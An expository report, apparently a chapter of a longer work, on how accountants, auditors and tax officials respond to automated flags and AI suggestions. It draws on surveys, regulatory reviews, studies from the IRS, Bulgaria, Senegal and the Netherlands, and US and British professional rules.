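Tax software can record which flags a reviewer closed, but no firm or vendor seems to have published such records. Most published evidence from everyday practice comes from surveys. The closest thing to a record of behaviour comes from bookkeeping, which produces many of the figures on a business client's return.

### The 2026 tax software survey

Two magazines of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) survey the institute's members about their software after each tax season. The Tax Adviser's *2026 tax software survey* (2026) received responses in June from 1,808 members who prepared returns for a fee. Of these, 65 per cent use AI for tax research and 32 per cent use it to communicate with clients. The share with no plans to use AI fell from 24.3 per cent in 2025 to 16 per cent.

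The survey also found that 93 per cent of respondents use no additional tool to review returns for planning opportunities, such as ways to reduce a client's tax. They may still see error flags, because the question didn't cover tools that look for errors and most respondents use programs with built-in diagnostics, such as UltraTax CS.

The published results do not cover how many flags a typical return produces, how many are false or how many the respondents dismiss. The Tax Adviser's *2025 tax software survey* (2025), with 2,011 respondents, also omits these figures. Members rated their programs on criteria such as ease of use, importing data and technical support. A program could score well on all of these even if six in seven of its flags were false.

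Nearly 15 per cent of respondents in 2026 wrote in a dislike of their own. The Tax Adviser mentions complaints about updates, state returns and price, but none about flags. These accountants may not mind false positives much, or they may be so used to them that they no longer see them as a fault.

Two other answers are indirectly relevant. Respondents rated their software only 3.4 out of 5 for importing data, and a wrongly imported figure can produce both an error and a flag. Only 41 per cent had received any training in their program. The rest had to learn what each class of diagnostic means on their own or from colleagues.

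*Tax industry trends 2026* (Thomson Reuters, 2026), a survey of more than 600 respondents, reports that 11 per cent use no automation, down from 18 per cent a year earlier. It also reports that 90 per cent of professionals want an AI tool's reasoning to be explainable before they trust it with client work. Thomson Reuters sells tools that offer such explanations, and that figure doesn't show how many people read them.

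### Accepting suggestions the software is unsure of

For *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's AI accounting software.

The software suggests a category for each transaction, such as meals or travel, and gives a confidence score that estimates how likely the category is to be correct. A low score works like a flag on the software's own suggestion, not on the accountant's entry. An accountant who accepts a low-scoring suggestion without checking it has both dismissed a flag and over-relied on the software.

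MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that experienced accountants were more likely than others to step in when confidence was low. However, accountants tended to follow the software when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions, and Choi and Xie warned that its errors could enter the accounts this way. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, writes that junior staff were more likely to accept output at face value, even when the software marked it as uncertain. The researchers are more cautious in the passage CFO Dive quotes, writing that less experienced accountants "may" rely on the AI's low-confidence suggestions or make too little use of its suggestions.

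These accounts do not include how many low-confidence suggestions the accountants changed, or how often a change was right. Accepting a doubtful suggestion can be sensible if the accountant would otherwise have to guess and the sum is too small to justify finding the receipt. But small errors add up and are hard to find later. In the United States, travel is generally fully deductible and meals are generally half deductible, so a $400 restaurant bill filed under travel overstates the deduction by $200. If the client's travel costs are normally $12,000, the bill raises them by about 3 per cent, and a tax program that flags changes of 10 per cent will not flag it.

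*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025) quotes Choi and Xie's finding that accountants with more experience used AI more for categorising transactions but less for accruals, which means recording income and costs in the period they belong to. One standard deviation of extra experience went with 6 per cent more use for the first task and 3 per cent less for the second. This is the opposite of what the theory of technology dominance predicts, which is that experienced people rely on a tool mainly when the task is hard. The differences are small, but they make sense if experts use AI where they can check its answer at a glance. An experienced tax reviewer might likewise accept help with matching wage statements but ignore a language model's assessment of an officer's salary.

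In the study, accountants who used AI supported 55 per cent more clients a week than those who did not, but more efficient accountants may have been quicker to adopt it. Firms using AI also kept their records in 12 per cent more categories, which makes the records more detailed but not necessarily more accurate. A pilot experiment provides better evidence on accuracy. Participants randomly assigned to have AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. Even if AI improves accuracy on average, errors can still get through where the AI is least certain.

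Nearly all the accountants surveyed used the partner company's software. They answered in November 2024 and March 2025, so the study describes earlier tools than those now on sale. According to Murray, accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for audit or tax strategy.

### What audit firms measure

Large audit firms have more resources than most tax practices to find out how their software affects the quality of their work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, asked the six largest firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. Some of these tools search all of a client's transactions for unusual patterns, much as anomaly detection searches a tax return.

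The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six firms formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms generally monitored only their more widely used tools, mainly by counting how many audit teams used them, and typically for licensing purposes. One firm set usage targets for certain key tools. Because it did not formally measure their effect on quality, the targets could encourage staff to use a tool that makes their work worse.

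All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. Such tests can show whether a tool flags the right items, but not whether auditors follow up the flags or stop looking elsewhere. The invented tax firm's results depended heavily on both. Only two firms stated a tool's limitations in the documents they used to approve it, although others said they covered limitations in training and guidance.

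The FRC collected most of this information in 2024, so the firms may have improved since. On 30 March 2026 it published guidance on generative AI and AI agents, which it described as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the guidance advises firms to monitor the tools for effects on audit quality. It also tells reviewers to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The FRC has not yet published evidence that firms are following this advice.

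The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), does not appear to have published an equivalent finding. Its staff reported in 2024, after what it called "limited outreach", that firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research. A PCAOB official quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* says inspectors try to understand each firm's approach to technology, which is different from measuring the technology's effect.

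Auditors lack an agreed measure of quality. In Accounting Today's *A fireside chat with the PCAOB's George Botic*, Botic, the board's acting chair, named defining audit quality as one of his three main concerns. Tax firms can measure quality more easily, because most items on a return have a correct answer that a second reviewer can establish.

### How often preparers make errors

To judge whether flags help, a firm needs to know how many errors its staff make without them. No good public figure exists. The closest evidence comes from American government studies of paid preparers that predate the current AI tools, and even those preparers almost certainly used software with basic diagnostics.

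In February 2014, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as taxpayers at 19 offices of commercial tax preparation chains. McTigue (2014), in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, reports that only two preparers calculated the correct refund. The errors ranged from $52 too low to $3,718 too high, and 13 preparers overstated the refund by $100 or more. The GAO visited no accounting firms, and it warns that its sample is too small to represent the whole industry.

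Many of these errors were ones that flags would rarely catch. In 12 visits, the preparer left out income that was not on a wage statement, such as a waitress's cash tips. A comparison with last year's return would miss the tips if she had never declared them. Two preparers showed the investigator the refund both with and without income from a side job, then left the income out. They already knew about the omission, so a flag would have given them no new information.

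A single omission could also make other lines wrong. When preparers left out the side income of a mechanic and his wife, the couple appeared to qualify for a tax credit for people on low incomes, and their refund was $2,677 to $3,281 too high. When Hageman's students gave the software one wrong answer, their errors clustered in the same way.

The GAO also analysed IRS audits of a sample of returns for tax years 2006 to 2009. An estimated 60 per cent of returns completed by paid preparers had an error that changed the tax or refund, compared with 50 per cent of self-prepared returns. Preparers handle more complicated returns, and some of the errors come from what the client told them, so the difference doesn't prove that preparers are worse at completing returns than their clients.

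These figures give a rough check on the invented tax firm, where 1 per cent of items were wrong. If 60 per cent of returns with 50 items each contain at least one error, then at least 1.2 per cent of all items are wrong. If the errors were spread at random, the share would be about 1.8 per cent. The precision of the software's louder setting would then be 23 per cent instead of 14, so more than three flags in four would still be false. The audits counted only the errors left on filed returns, so they missed any that preparers had already corrected.

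The evidence has changed little since. The GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) still cites the 2014 visits and the 2006–2009 audits. During the 2025 filing season, the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit group, sent testers to preparers without professional credentials, making 53 visits according to Thomson Reuters' *New report fuels calls to regulate uncredentialed tax preparers*. Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* reports that preparers under-reported cash income, invented deductions and routinely failed to ask about the client's household and income. These are failures to ask the client or to record the truth, whereas flags mostly check what someone has already typed.

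### IRIS's projection of 95 per cent fewer errors

IRIS projects a far larger improvement than any in the published evidence. Mrazikova, in *How IRIS is using AI to help accountants*, says the company expects its AI to cut errors by 95 per cent and preparation time by up to 62.5 per cent once all three phases are in place. The first phase is the anomaly detector, the second adds checks against HMRC's rules and automatic extraction of data from documents, and the third is full automation.

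Mrazikova gives no baseline, method or study for the 95 per cent figure. If it refers to the errors left on filed returns, it is very demanding. The invented firm's reviewer misses 200 of 500 errors without software, so a 95 per cent reduction would leave only ten. If the software only flags errors and she finds 30 per cent of those it misses, it would need a hit rate of about 97 per cent, and she would have to follow up every true flag. IRIS may expect automatic extraction to prevent many errors before they need flagging. That would make the target easier to reach, but reaching it would not show much about how well the flags work.

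Mrazikova estimates that a firm filing 500 returns would save 1,250 hours, or two and a half hours per return, which implies that a return now takes four hours and would take one and a half. Some of the saving may come from reading fewer unflagged lines, which would make it harder to also reduce errors.

The closest published comparison is Hageman's experiment, in which switching from paper to TurboTax reduced the average number of errors by about a fifth and their average size by 78 per cent. A firm that adds anomaly detection to software it already uses is making a smaller change and would probably see a smaller benefit.

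### What people can report about their own reliance

Reviewers can report what software they use, whether they have had training and how much time false positives take. They know much less about their own over-reliance. A reviewer who is falsely reassured does not know that the return contains an error, and one who defers to a false positive believes that she has corrected a mistake. Dismissing flags is easier to report, because reviewers may remember closing them unread, but few would want to admit it to an employer.

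Over-reliance also makes software look more accurate to its user. Suppose the invented firm's reviewer corrects 280 of the 400 flagged errors and finds 30 of the 100 that the software missed. She knows of 310 errors, of which the software flagged 280, so its hit rate seems to her to be 90 per cent when it is really 80 per cent (400 of 500). If she stops reading unflagged lines, she finds none of the missed errors and the software appears to catch everything. The reviewers who rely on the software most will therefore sincerely rate it highest.

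In Choi and Xie's survey, 62 per cent of accountants were worried about errors in AI-generated reports, yet the records show that accountants tended to accept doubtful suggestions. The published results do not link each accountant's survey answers to their records, so the people who worried may not be the ones who accepted the suggestions. Even so, a firm should not assume that staff who express concern about AI check more carefully.

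*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI at work, cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey can't show whether the confidence or the critical thinking came first, and people who think less critically may also be worse at judging how critically they think. The review also notes that less skilled workers' trust in AI agents rose more after they had used them. It raises the possibility, so far untested, that trust grows fastest among those least able to judge when it is deserved.

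Records of results can reveal changes that people may not notice in themselves. The same review describes a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found an adenoma in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent. The study's design can't establish that AI caused the fall. Asking the doctors whether their skill had declined would have been a poor way to find out, because a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't know it was there.

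## What tax authorities' own flagging systems show

Tax authorities run automated flagging systems on far more returns than any firm prepares, and some of the results are published by outside inspectors. Their reports include figures for how often flags are false, which neither vendors nor firms provide. These flags usually mark a whole return as possible fraud, rather than a single line as a possible mistake, as tax software does. The officials who handle them also have no clients to satisfy.

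Most published figures describe the systems' errors. There is much less evidence on how officials respond to flags, and the best of it comes from an experiment in Senegal.

### How a flagged return reaches an official

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Part of the increase reflects late record-keeping, since the IRS had started dozens of these projects before it listed them. Forty-three of the 126 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation.

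In most of these compliance systems, a model analyses large numbers of returns or fraud reports and produces a risk score or recommendation. An official reviews the output and decides whether to open an audit or investigation. Diagnostics in tax software normally name the problem, but a score alone does not, so the official has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with the return.

The IRS uses identity theft filters to screen returns before it pays refunds, because a thief can file a false return with someone else's Social Security number and collect the refund. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes the process in *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026). The IRS had 76 filters in the 2025 filing season, each with its own criteria drawn from known and suspected thefts. When a filter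 selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and compares the return with other data. If the data confirm that the return is authentic, the IRS releases it without contacting anyone.

Otherwise the IRS sends the taxpayer a letter. She can confirm her identity online, by phone, in person or by post. If she can't, or if she says the return isn't hers, the IRS stops processing it and puts a marker on her account. In 2024, the filters selected 4.4 million returns and the IRS sent 3.7 million letters, so in most cases the taxpayer resolved the flag. Error figures for these filters are therefore almost no evidence of whether IRS staff trust the filters too much or too little.

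### How often the filters are wrong

TIGTA gives the share of selected returns that turned out to be legitimate:

| Returns processed in | Legitimate share of selected returns |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2022 | 59% on average, ranging from 47% to 63% |
| 2023 | 55% |
| 2024 | 52% |

In her annual report for 2018, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who leads an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, said that 63 per cent of the returns selected by the identity theft filters were legitimate. For the filters that looked for other kinds of refund fraud, the share was 81 per cent. The identity theft filters have since improved, but more than half of the returns they select are still legitimate.

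These percentages concern precision, meaning how often a flag is correct. The same filters look much better by their false alarm rate. TIGTA notes that they selected 2.4 million legitimate returns in 2024, which is 1.4 per cent of the 163.5 million returns filed. The filters were therefore right about more than 98 per cent of honest taxpayers, even though most of the returns they selected were legitimate.

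By the end of 2024, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 of the 4.4 million returns selected that year, about 4 per cent. Another 2.4 million were legitimate, which leaves roughly 1.8 million in neither group. Many of these are probably thefts, since a thief will struggle to prove he is the person whose number he stole. Others may belong to honest people who moved house or didn't understand the letter. Precision for 2024 therefore lies somewhere between 4 per cent, if none of the unresolved returns were thefts, and 48 per cent, if all of them were.

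TIGTA also reports that the IRS widened some filters that had excluded returns with a particular feature, which is redacted in the published report, because officials had noticed more fraud among those returns. After the change, the number of these returns selected rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the share of those selected that were legitimate rose from 22 to 50 per cent.

Those percentages imply that the filters selected about 61,000 suspicious returns of this type in 2023 and 131,500 in 2024, slightly more than double. The number of legitimate returns selected rose more than sevenfold, from about 17,000 to 131,500. About 62 per cent of the 185,000 extra selections were legitimate. The additional flags were therefore less accurate than the existing ones, as signal detection theory predicts when someone lowers a response threshold. The comparison isn't a clean test of that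 prediction, since fraud of this type was also increasing and the IRS was still reviewing returns from both years when TIGTA collected the data.

None of these figures gives a hit rate. The IRS does learn about some misses, because a thief's return that gets through eventually conflicts with the real taxpayer's. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds* reports that the agency ended the 2025 fiscal year with 316,000 unresolved identity theft cases. These appear to be mainly victims' cases, not returns waiting for a reply to a letter. The backlog may have built up over several years, so it can't be turned into a hit rate, but it shows that many thefts get past the filters.

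The filters also depend on forms that often reach the IRS after the return does. Banks and pension funds have until 31 March to send some of the forms reporting what they paid people, but taxpayers start filing in January. In the 2024 season, 15 million of the 20 million returns reporting pension and retirement payouts arrived before the IRS had the matching form. Without the form, the filter has nothing to compare the return with, just as tax software can't check a K-1 that the client never sent.

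### What happened to the legitimate refunds

Once taxpayers had confirmed their identity, the IRS posted their returns within 13 days on average in 2023 and 2024. That average excludes the time the letter takes to arrive and the taxpayer takes to respond, which TIGTA did not assess. The National Taxpayer Advocate's estimate is much longer. According to TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*, the IRS flagged about 2.1 million returns as possible identity theft in one season and typically took several months to resolve them. Both estimates can be correct, since they appear to measure from different starting points.

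Identity theft is one of several reasons for delay. The same article reports that the IRS suspended over 13 million returns for additional review of any kind. *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (Bramwell, 2026) lists suspended returns among the Advocate's criticisms of the following season, in 2026, which the IRS ran with 27 per cent fewer staff.

The IRS clears some selected returns without sending the taxpayer a letter. In 2024 and 2025 (up to November), it resolved 955,000 selections from its own data. A weekly analysis also removes returns that have a low probability of being thefts, and the IRS released almost 634,000 this way over three years without authenticating the filers. In effect, the agency dismisses flags in bulk by a fixed rule. This is more consistent than leaving the decision to tired staff, but TIGTA does not report how many of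 the released returns were thefts.

The IRS credits the filters with protecting $4.2 billion in 2024, or about $1,750 for every legitimate return they selected. On those figures, the filters do more good than harm unless a false flag costs the taxpayer and the IRS more than $1,750 combined. A delay of a few months would rarely cost that much, but the government keeps the money while honest taxpayers wait. IRS officials defend the delays by pointing out that a theft the filters miss is worse for the victim, whose case takes about 18 months to resolve.

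This argument for accepting low precision doesn't apply to tax firms, because a held refund usually arrives in the end, whereas a client may never recover a lawful deduction that her preparer deleted. The closest equivalent at the IRS is an honest taxpayer who never answers the letter, and whose refund stays unpaid even though no official has decided that she isn't entitled to it.

### The Bulgarian VAT funnel

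Bulgaria's figures are older than the IRS's, but they also cover the step in which officials choose which flags to follow up. Value added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production, and a business can reclaim the VAT it paid on purchases. Fraudsters exploit this by claiming refunds on sham trades and then disappearing.

*Detecting anomalies in heterogeneous population-scale VAT networks* (Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues, 2021) analyses the returns of all 312,762 Bulgarian businesses registered for VAT in 2016 and 2017. The tax agency classed about 1 per cent of them as high-risk in an average month, using past fraud cases and its staff's working knowledge. It ranked businesses on criteria including their size, labour costs and how much they traded with other high-risk businesses.

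The agency prioritised about 15,000 returns. Officials examined 500 of them and found about 100 frauds, a precision of about 20 per cent among the flags they checked. Nobody knows how many of the other 14,500 returns were fraudulent. If officials chose the 500 at random, about 2,900 more frauds went unexamined. If the 500 included every fraud on the list, the precision of the whole list was about 0.7 per cent.

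The truth is presumably between these extremes, depending on how well the officials chose. The three totals aren't enough to measure this. To do so, the agency would have had to examine a random sample of the returns the officials passed over.

Alexopoulos and colleagues trained their own model to predict which businesses would be high-risk, and found that information about who traded with whom improved its predictions. But the model learned from the agency's existing labels. A type of fraud that officials had never recognised would be missing from those labels, so the model could score well and still miss it.

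### Senegal's inspectors and the cases they did not choose

Until 2018, inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited. The tax authority then let economists use a risk score to select some of the firms. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and preliminary results.

The score combined two kinds of indicator. A discrepancy was a conflict between a firm's declaration and outside records, such as reported turnover lower than its customs records implied. An anomaly was an unusual figure compared with those of other firms of similar size in the same sector, such as a very low profit margin. Each indicator's value depended on the size of the irregularity, and the researchers added up the weighted values over four years. They gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly might only reflect a bad year or poor management.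 Tax software checks for discrepancies when it compares a return with source documents, and for anomalies when it compares the return with an average.

Inspectors chose half of the firms for full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and the other half were selected using the score. Desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, also included some firms chosen at random. Inspectors could see which cases they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets marked these "New methods". They had a note explaining the indicators, and the researchers presented the method at a workshop. Nothing about the inspectors' pay or promotion changed.

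The later results, which Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, summarise, favour the inspectors:

| | Audits from the score, compared with inspectors' choices |
|---|---|
| Carried out | 17 percentage points less likely |
| Evasion detected | 47% less |
| Cost-effectiveness | Lower |
| Corruption | No reduction |

The size of the gap is uncertain. In the 2022 version, inspectors were only four points less likely to start an audit from the score, and the amounts recovered did not differ significantly. Another version of the abstract gives 89 per cent less evasion instead of 47. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 47 per cent figure, and a World Bank team has confirmed that the data and code reproduce the results. This rules out a calculation error, but the study's design could still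 be weak.

Leaving an assigned audit undone is close to dismissing the flag, and 17 points represents many undone audits. The inspectors weren't necessarily careless, because if the cases chosen by the score did yield less, an inspector with too little time was right to start with her own. The economists attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They also estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

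However, the yield of an audit depends partly on how hard the inspector looks. An inspector who expects nothing from a "New methods" case may spend less time on it, find less, and conclude that she was right. Because inspectors knew where each case came from, the experiment can't fully distinguish a weak score from weak effort. The random desk audits help somewhat because they carried the same label. If the cases picked by the score yielded more than the random ones, the score must have contained useful information, whatever the inspectors thought of it.

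Inspectors also favoured large firms. The firms they chose reported 50 to 80 per cent more revenue than those the score selected, and inspectors were more likely to start an audit if the firm was large. This makes sense for an authority trying to raise money, since the same rate of evasion yields more at a bigger firm. But size did not fully explain which audits they started, because at nearly every firm size they were less likely to start a case selected by the score than one they had chosen themselves.

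In the 2022 results, the score was better than the inspectors at finding evasion where outside records, such as customs data, existed, and worse where they did not. Only about 28 per cent of firms had such records. For tax review, this suggests that flags based on a conflicting document deserve more trust than flags based on an unusual figure, and that a reviewer's knowledge of the client is most useful where there is no document to compare.

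The researchers also tested whether explanations help. For a random sample of desk audits, they gave inspectors either a readable file of data on the firm or a list of the three main risks behind its score. The explanations made inspectors more likely to start the audit, but the inspectors did not recover significantly more. Vendors of AI review tools promote the explanations attached to each flag. If tax reviewers responded like these inspectors, explanations would lead them to follow up more flags without necessarily finding more errors. The outcome data were incomplete at that stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

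Another study from Senegal reached the opposite conclusion about officials and algorithms. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) varied how much say officials had in assessing property tax in Dakar. Algorithms were more accurate than officials, and systems that relied entirely on rules did better than those that mixed rules with officials' judgement. Valuing a building differs from finding hidden income because a building's size and location are visible and go into the formula, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to keep the relevant facts out of the data. Most errors on a tax return fall between the two, since an honest client's papers contain the correct information but the return may not.

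Neither study covers staff checking a return line by line. Inspectors choosing which firms to audit can take only a limited number of cases, so ignoring one flag frees them to pursue another case. A tax reviewer has to sign off every return, including those that look unpromising.

### High-risk scores without reasons in the Netherlands

Dutch officials received even less information than the Senegalese inspectors. The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits, and from 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), were not told why an application had scored highly.

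An official in that position can't test the reason for a flag and reject it. She can search the whole file for something wrong, or she can treat the score itself as evidence. Either response makes a false positive more dangerous. If she searches long enough, she may well find a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and under the rules of the time a minor fault could cost a family its entire benefit for the year.

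The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had discriminated by using applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in the risk model. That December, a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its treatment of parents. Benefits staff had followed an all-or-nothing approach to recovering money, which left almost no room to consider a family's circumstances. The government resigned in January 2021.

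Neither inquiry appears to have measured how the scores affected staff judgement, for example by counting how often officials cleared a high-risk application or by comparing their decisions with and without a score. Officials may have trusted the algorithm too much, as is often said of the scandal, but the inquiries' findings are equally consistent with officials who doubted the scores and had no power to act on their doubts. Many of the affected families came under suspicion without being selected by the model, because the authority's fraud team was investigating a childcare agency they used and treated the agency's customers as a group.

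A tax reviewer has more freedom than these officials because she can check the documents and close a flag if they support the entry. Her position is most like theirs when software marks a whole return as high-risk without identifying a specific line.

### Who watches the systems

To improve a flagging system, a tax authority needs to know whether the returns it flags contain errors. IRS officials told GAO that this is becoming harder because, with fewer enforcement staff, the agency will do fewer audits and have less data on their results. It may therefore be unable to train new models reliably or to retrain old ones when the law changes. One official said the IRS might no longer deploy a model that ranks returns for audit, because there may be nobody to do the audits. The IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI across the agency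 lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

Losing audit data matters most for the errors that flagging systems miss. Models learn from audited returns, and officials mostly audit returns that something has marked as suspicious, so the data omit kinds of errors that never attract attention. This makes the IRS audits of a sample of returns, which the GAO used to study paid preparers, valuable, but they are now well over a decade old.

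The GAO examined how the IRS uses, records and manages AI, but did not assess how accurate its models are or how often officials overrule them. It found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory did not explain how the system would benefit the agency, and that several AI tools for building criminal cases were missing from the inventory. In February 2026, the IRS reintroduced a review in which tax, data and legal specialists check AI systems the agency classes as high-impact.

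Australia's national auditor found similar gaps at the Australian Taxation Office, which uses AI to detect fraud, communicate with taxpayers and help them file. Leahey (2025), in *Week in Insights*, reports that the office did not sufficiently monitor the 43 AI models it had in service and had not carried out ethical assessments for nearly three-quarters of its models. Without sufficient monitoring, the office could not show that the models performed well, although this does not prove that they performed badly. The six British audit firms similarly could not show that their tools improved their audits.

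Leahey adds that the office had not ensured its models were reproducible or auditable. If nobody can reconstruct why a model flagged a return, nobody can later judge whether an official's decision to follow or ignore the flag was reasonable given the information she had.

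## Professional rules and court cases

A tax professional who ignores a flag may have to defend that decision to a regulator, a court or her client, whereas a tax official who wrongly ignores one rarely bears the consequences herself. In *AI Risk Register for Tax Authorities* and its companion register for preparers, Danny Werfel, who led the IRS from 2023 to 2025, notes that a vendor contract can give a firm a remedy but can't transfer the signing preparer's professional responsibility.

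### The AICPA's standard on tools

The AICPA's Statements on Standards for Tax Services bind every member who provides tax services, and many state boards of accountancy have adopted some or all of them as licensing rules. Section 1.4, in force since January 2024, allows members to rely reasonably on a tool if they use professional judgement and care, but their other obligations still apply. The definition of a tool includes tax preparation software, data analytics, statistical models and AI, so it covers both fixed-rule diagnostics and a language model's list of risks. According to The Tax Adviser's *Proposed AICPA tax standards address new concerns*, the drafters wanted to protect members, who had no written standard allowing them to rely on tools.

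How much a member must check depends on the tool. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* points out that someone who verified every result would gain nothing from using the software. A spreadsheet's addition probably needs no detailed review, but a chatbot's answer to a legal question does, including a check of its sources.

An error flag is closer to the chatbot's answer, because someone still has to decide whether the entry is lawful. Although the standard doesn't mention flags, the same reasoning suggests that a reviewer can trust the software's sums but has little basis for treating an unflagged entry as correct when the vendor publishes no hit rate. According to the article, a member may use a chatbot as a second reviewer of her own conclusion, provided it doesn't just reinforce her confirmation bias. An empty diagnostics list carries a similar risk if she opens it after deciding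 the return is finished.

*SSTS 1.4*, a Tax Adviser column written with small firms in mind, suggests asking, among other questions, whether a tool produces work at least as good as the member would produce without it. The software fails that test if the invented firm's reviewer catches 280 errors with it and 300 without. The column also advises members to reconsider a tool that makes frequent errors, but leaves open whether a false positive counts as an error. If it does, a tool with 14 per cent precision needs reconsidering every year.

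The column also gives the example of a program that can complete the due-diligence checklist for a tax credit with minimal input, even though the preparer has to question the client more thoroughly to establish eligibility. Clearing the program's last diagnostic therefore doesn't prove that the preparer has done the required work.

### Three duties in Circular 230

Circular 230 contains the US Treasury's rules for people who practise before the IRS, mainly lawyers, certified public accountants and IRS-licensed enrolled agents. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that merely preparing returns isn't practice before the IRS. Many uncredentialed preparers therefore fall outside the rules, though they can still incur preparer penalties.

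Section 10.22 requires due diligence in preparing, approving and filing returns. It also presumes that a practitioner was diligent in relying on another person's work if she took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. Software isn't a person, so the presumption doesn't obviously help someone who relied on a diagnostics list. Accounting Today's *AI due diligence and the new IRS*, an opinion piece, argues that practitioners should apply the same four-part test to AI. It adds that the technology amendments to Circular 230 that the Treasury proposed in 2024 were not yet final.

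Under section 10.34(d), a practitioner may generally rely in good faith on what the client tells her without verifying it. But she can't ignore the implications of information she has received or actually knows, and she must make reasonable inquiries if that information appears incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent with an important fact.

Under section 10.36, whoever runs a firm's tax practice must take reasonable steps to ensure that it has adequate procedures. That person can face discipline if they fail to do so through wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence and the firm's staff show a pattern of breaches. The same applies if they know, or should know, of such a pattern and don't act promptly. One badly judged dismissal of a flag is unlikely to count as a pattern. The risk of discipline would be greater if staff cleared hundreds of flags without reading them, especially if the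 firm's software recorded this.

### The June 2026 alert on AI

The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which enforces Circular 230, issued an alert on generative AI on 24 June 2026. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints it in full. OPR tells practitioners to verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, and not to rely solely on AI. It interprets the competence rule as requiring them to understand how an AI system works and where it fails. For written advice, it warns that relying on a system with opaque logic may be unreasonable. It also says firms should train staff, vet outside tools, monitor accuracy and document how they verified the output.

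The National Law Review's *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) Issues AI Guidance* (2026) concludes that OPR's alert applies existing duties and creates no new ones. OPR doesn't discuss software diagnostics in the alert, and its examples concern AI-written text, such as invented citations. A language model's list of risks is also AI-written text, so the advice seems to apply to it too. A reviewer who deletes a deduction because it is on the list, without checking the receipts, has relied solely on AI just as much as one who adds a deduction that AI suggested.

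In the alert, OPR also warns that billing clients for time that AI saved may breach the rule against unconscionable fees. This is no reason to skip a check, because a preparer who spends ten minutes reading a client's diary has actually worked those ten minutes.

### The British rules

Seven British professional bodies, including the Chartered Institute of Taxation and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), share a code called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT). Members must follow it in tax work, and the latest edition took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cattell, *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work*, 2026). On 19 January, the seven bodies added guidance on AI. This guidance covers members in practice, business and the public sector who use AI tools, or are considering them, when advising on UK tax (ICAEW, *Topical guidance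 covering the application of PCRT*, 2026).

The guidance leaves responsibility with the adviser, as the American rules do. According to ACCA's summary, *New PCRT guidance issued*, it treats AI output as no substitute for authoritative tax advice and calls for safeguards against unchecked use. ACCA describes AI tools as systems that infer patterns and produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. IRIS's detector, which uses a language model, seems to fit that description, while a fixed rule that flags a missing form probably doesn't. The code's general duties would still apply to a reviewer who closed either kind of flag.

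*Updated PCRT and new AI Topical Guidance*, an article in the British magazine *Tax Adviser*, reminds members that following Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation (PCRT) helps protect them from disciplinary action. The Taxation Disciplinary Board applies the version in force at the time of the incident. A complaint in 2028 about a flag dismissed this year would therefore be judged under the 2026 edition, so a firm needs to keep a record of the procedures it followed at the time.

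### Software as a defence in court

Taxpayers who blame their software usually lose in the US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the court remarked that tax preparation software is only as good as the information a person enters. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), it held that misusing TurboTax, even by accident, was no defence to the accuracy penalty, which is generally 20 per cent of the underpaid tax. In *Bulakites v. Commissioner* (2017), it also rejected reliance on tax software as a defence.

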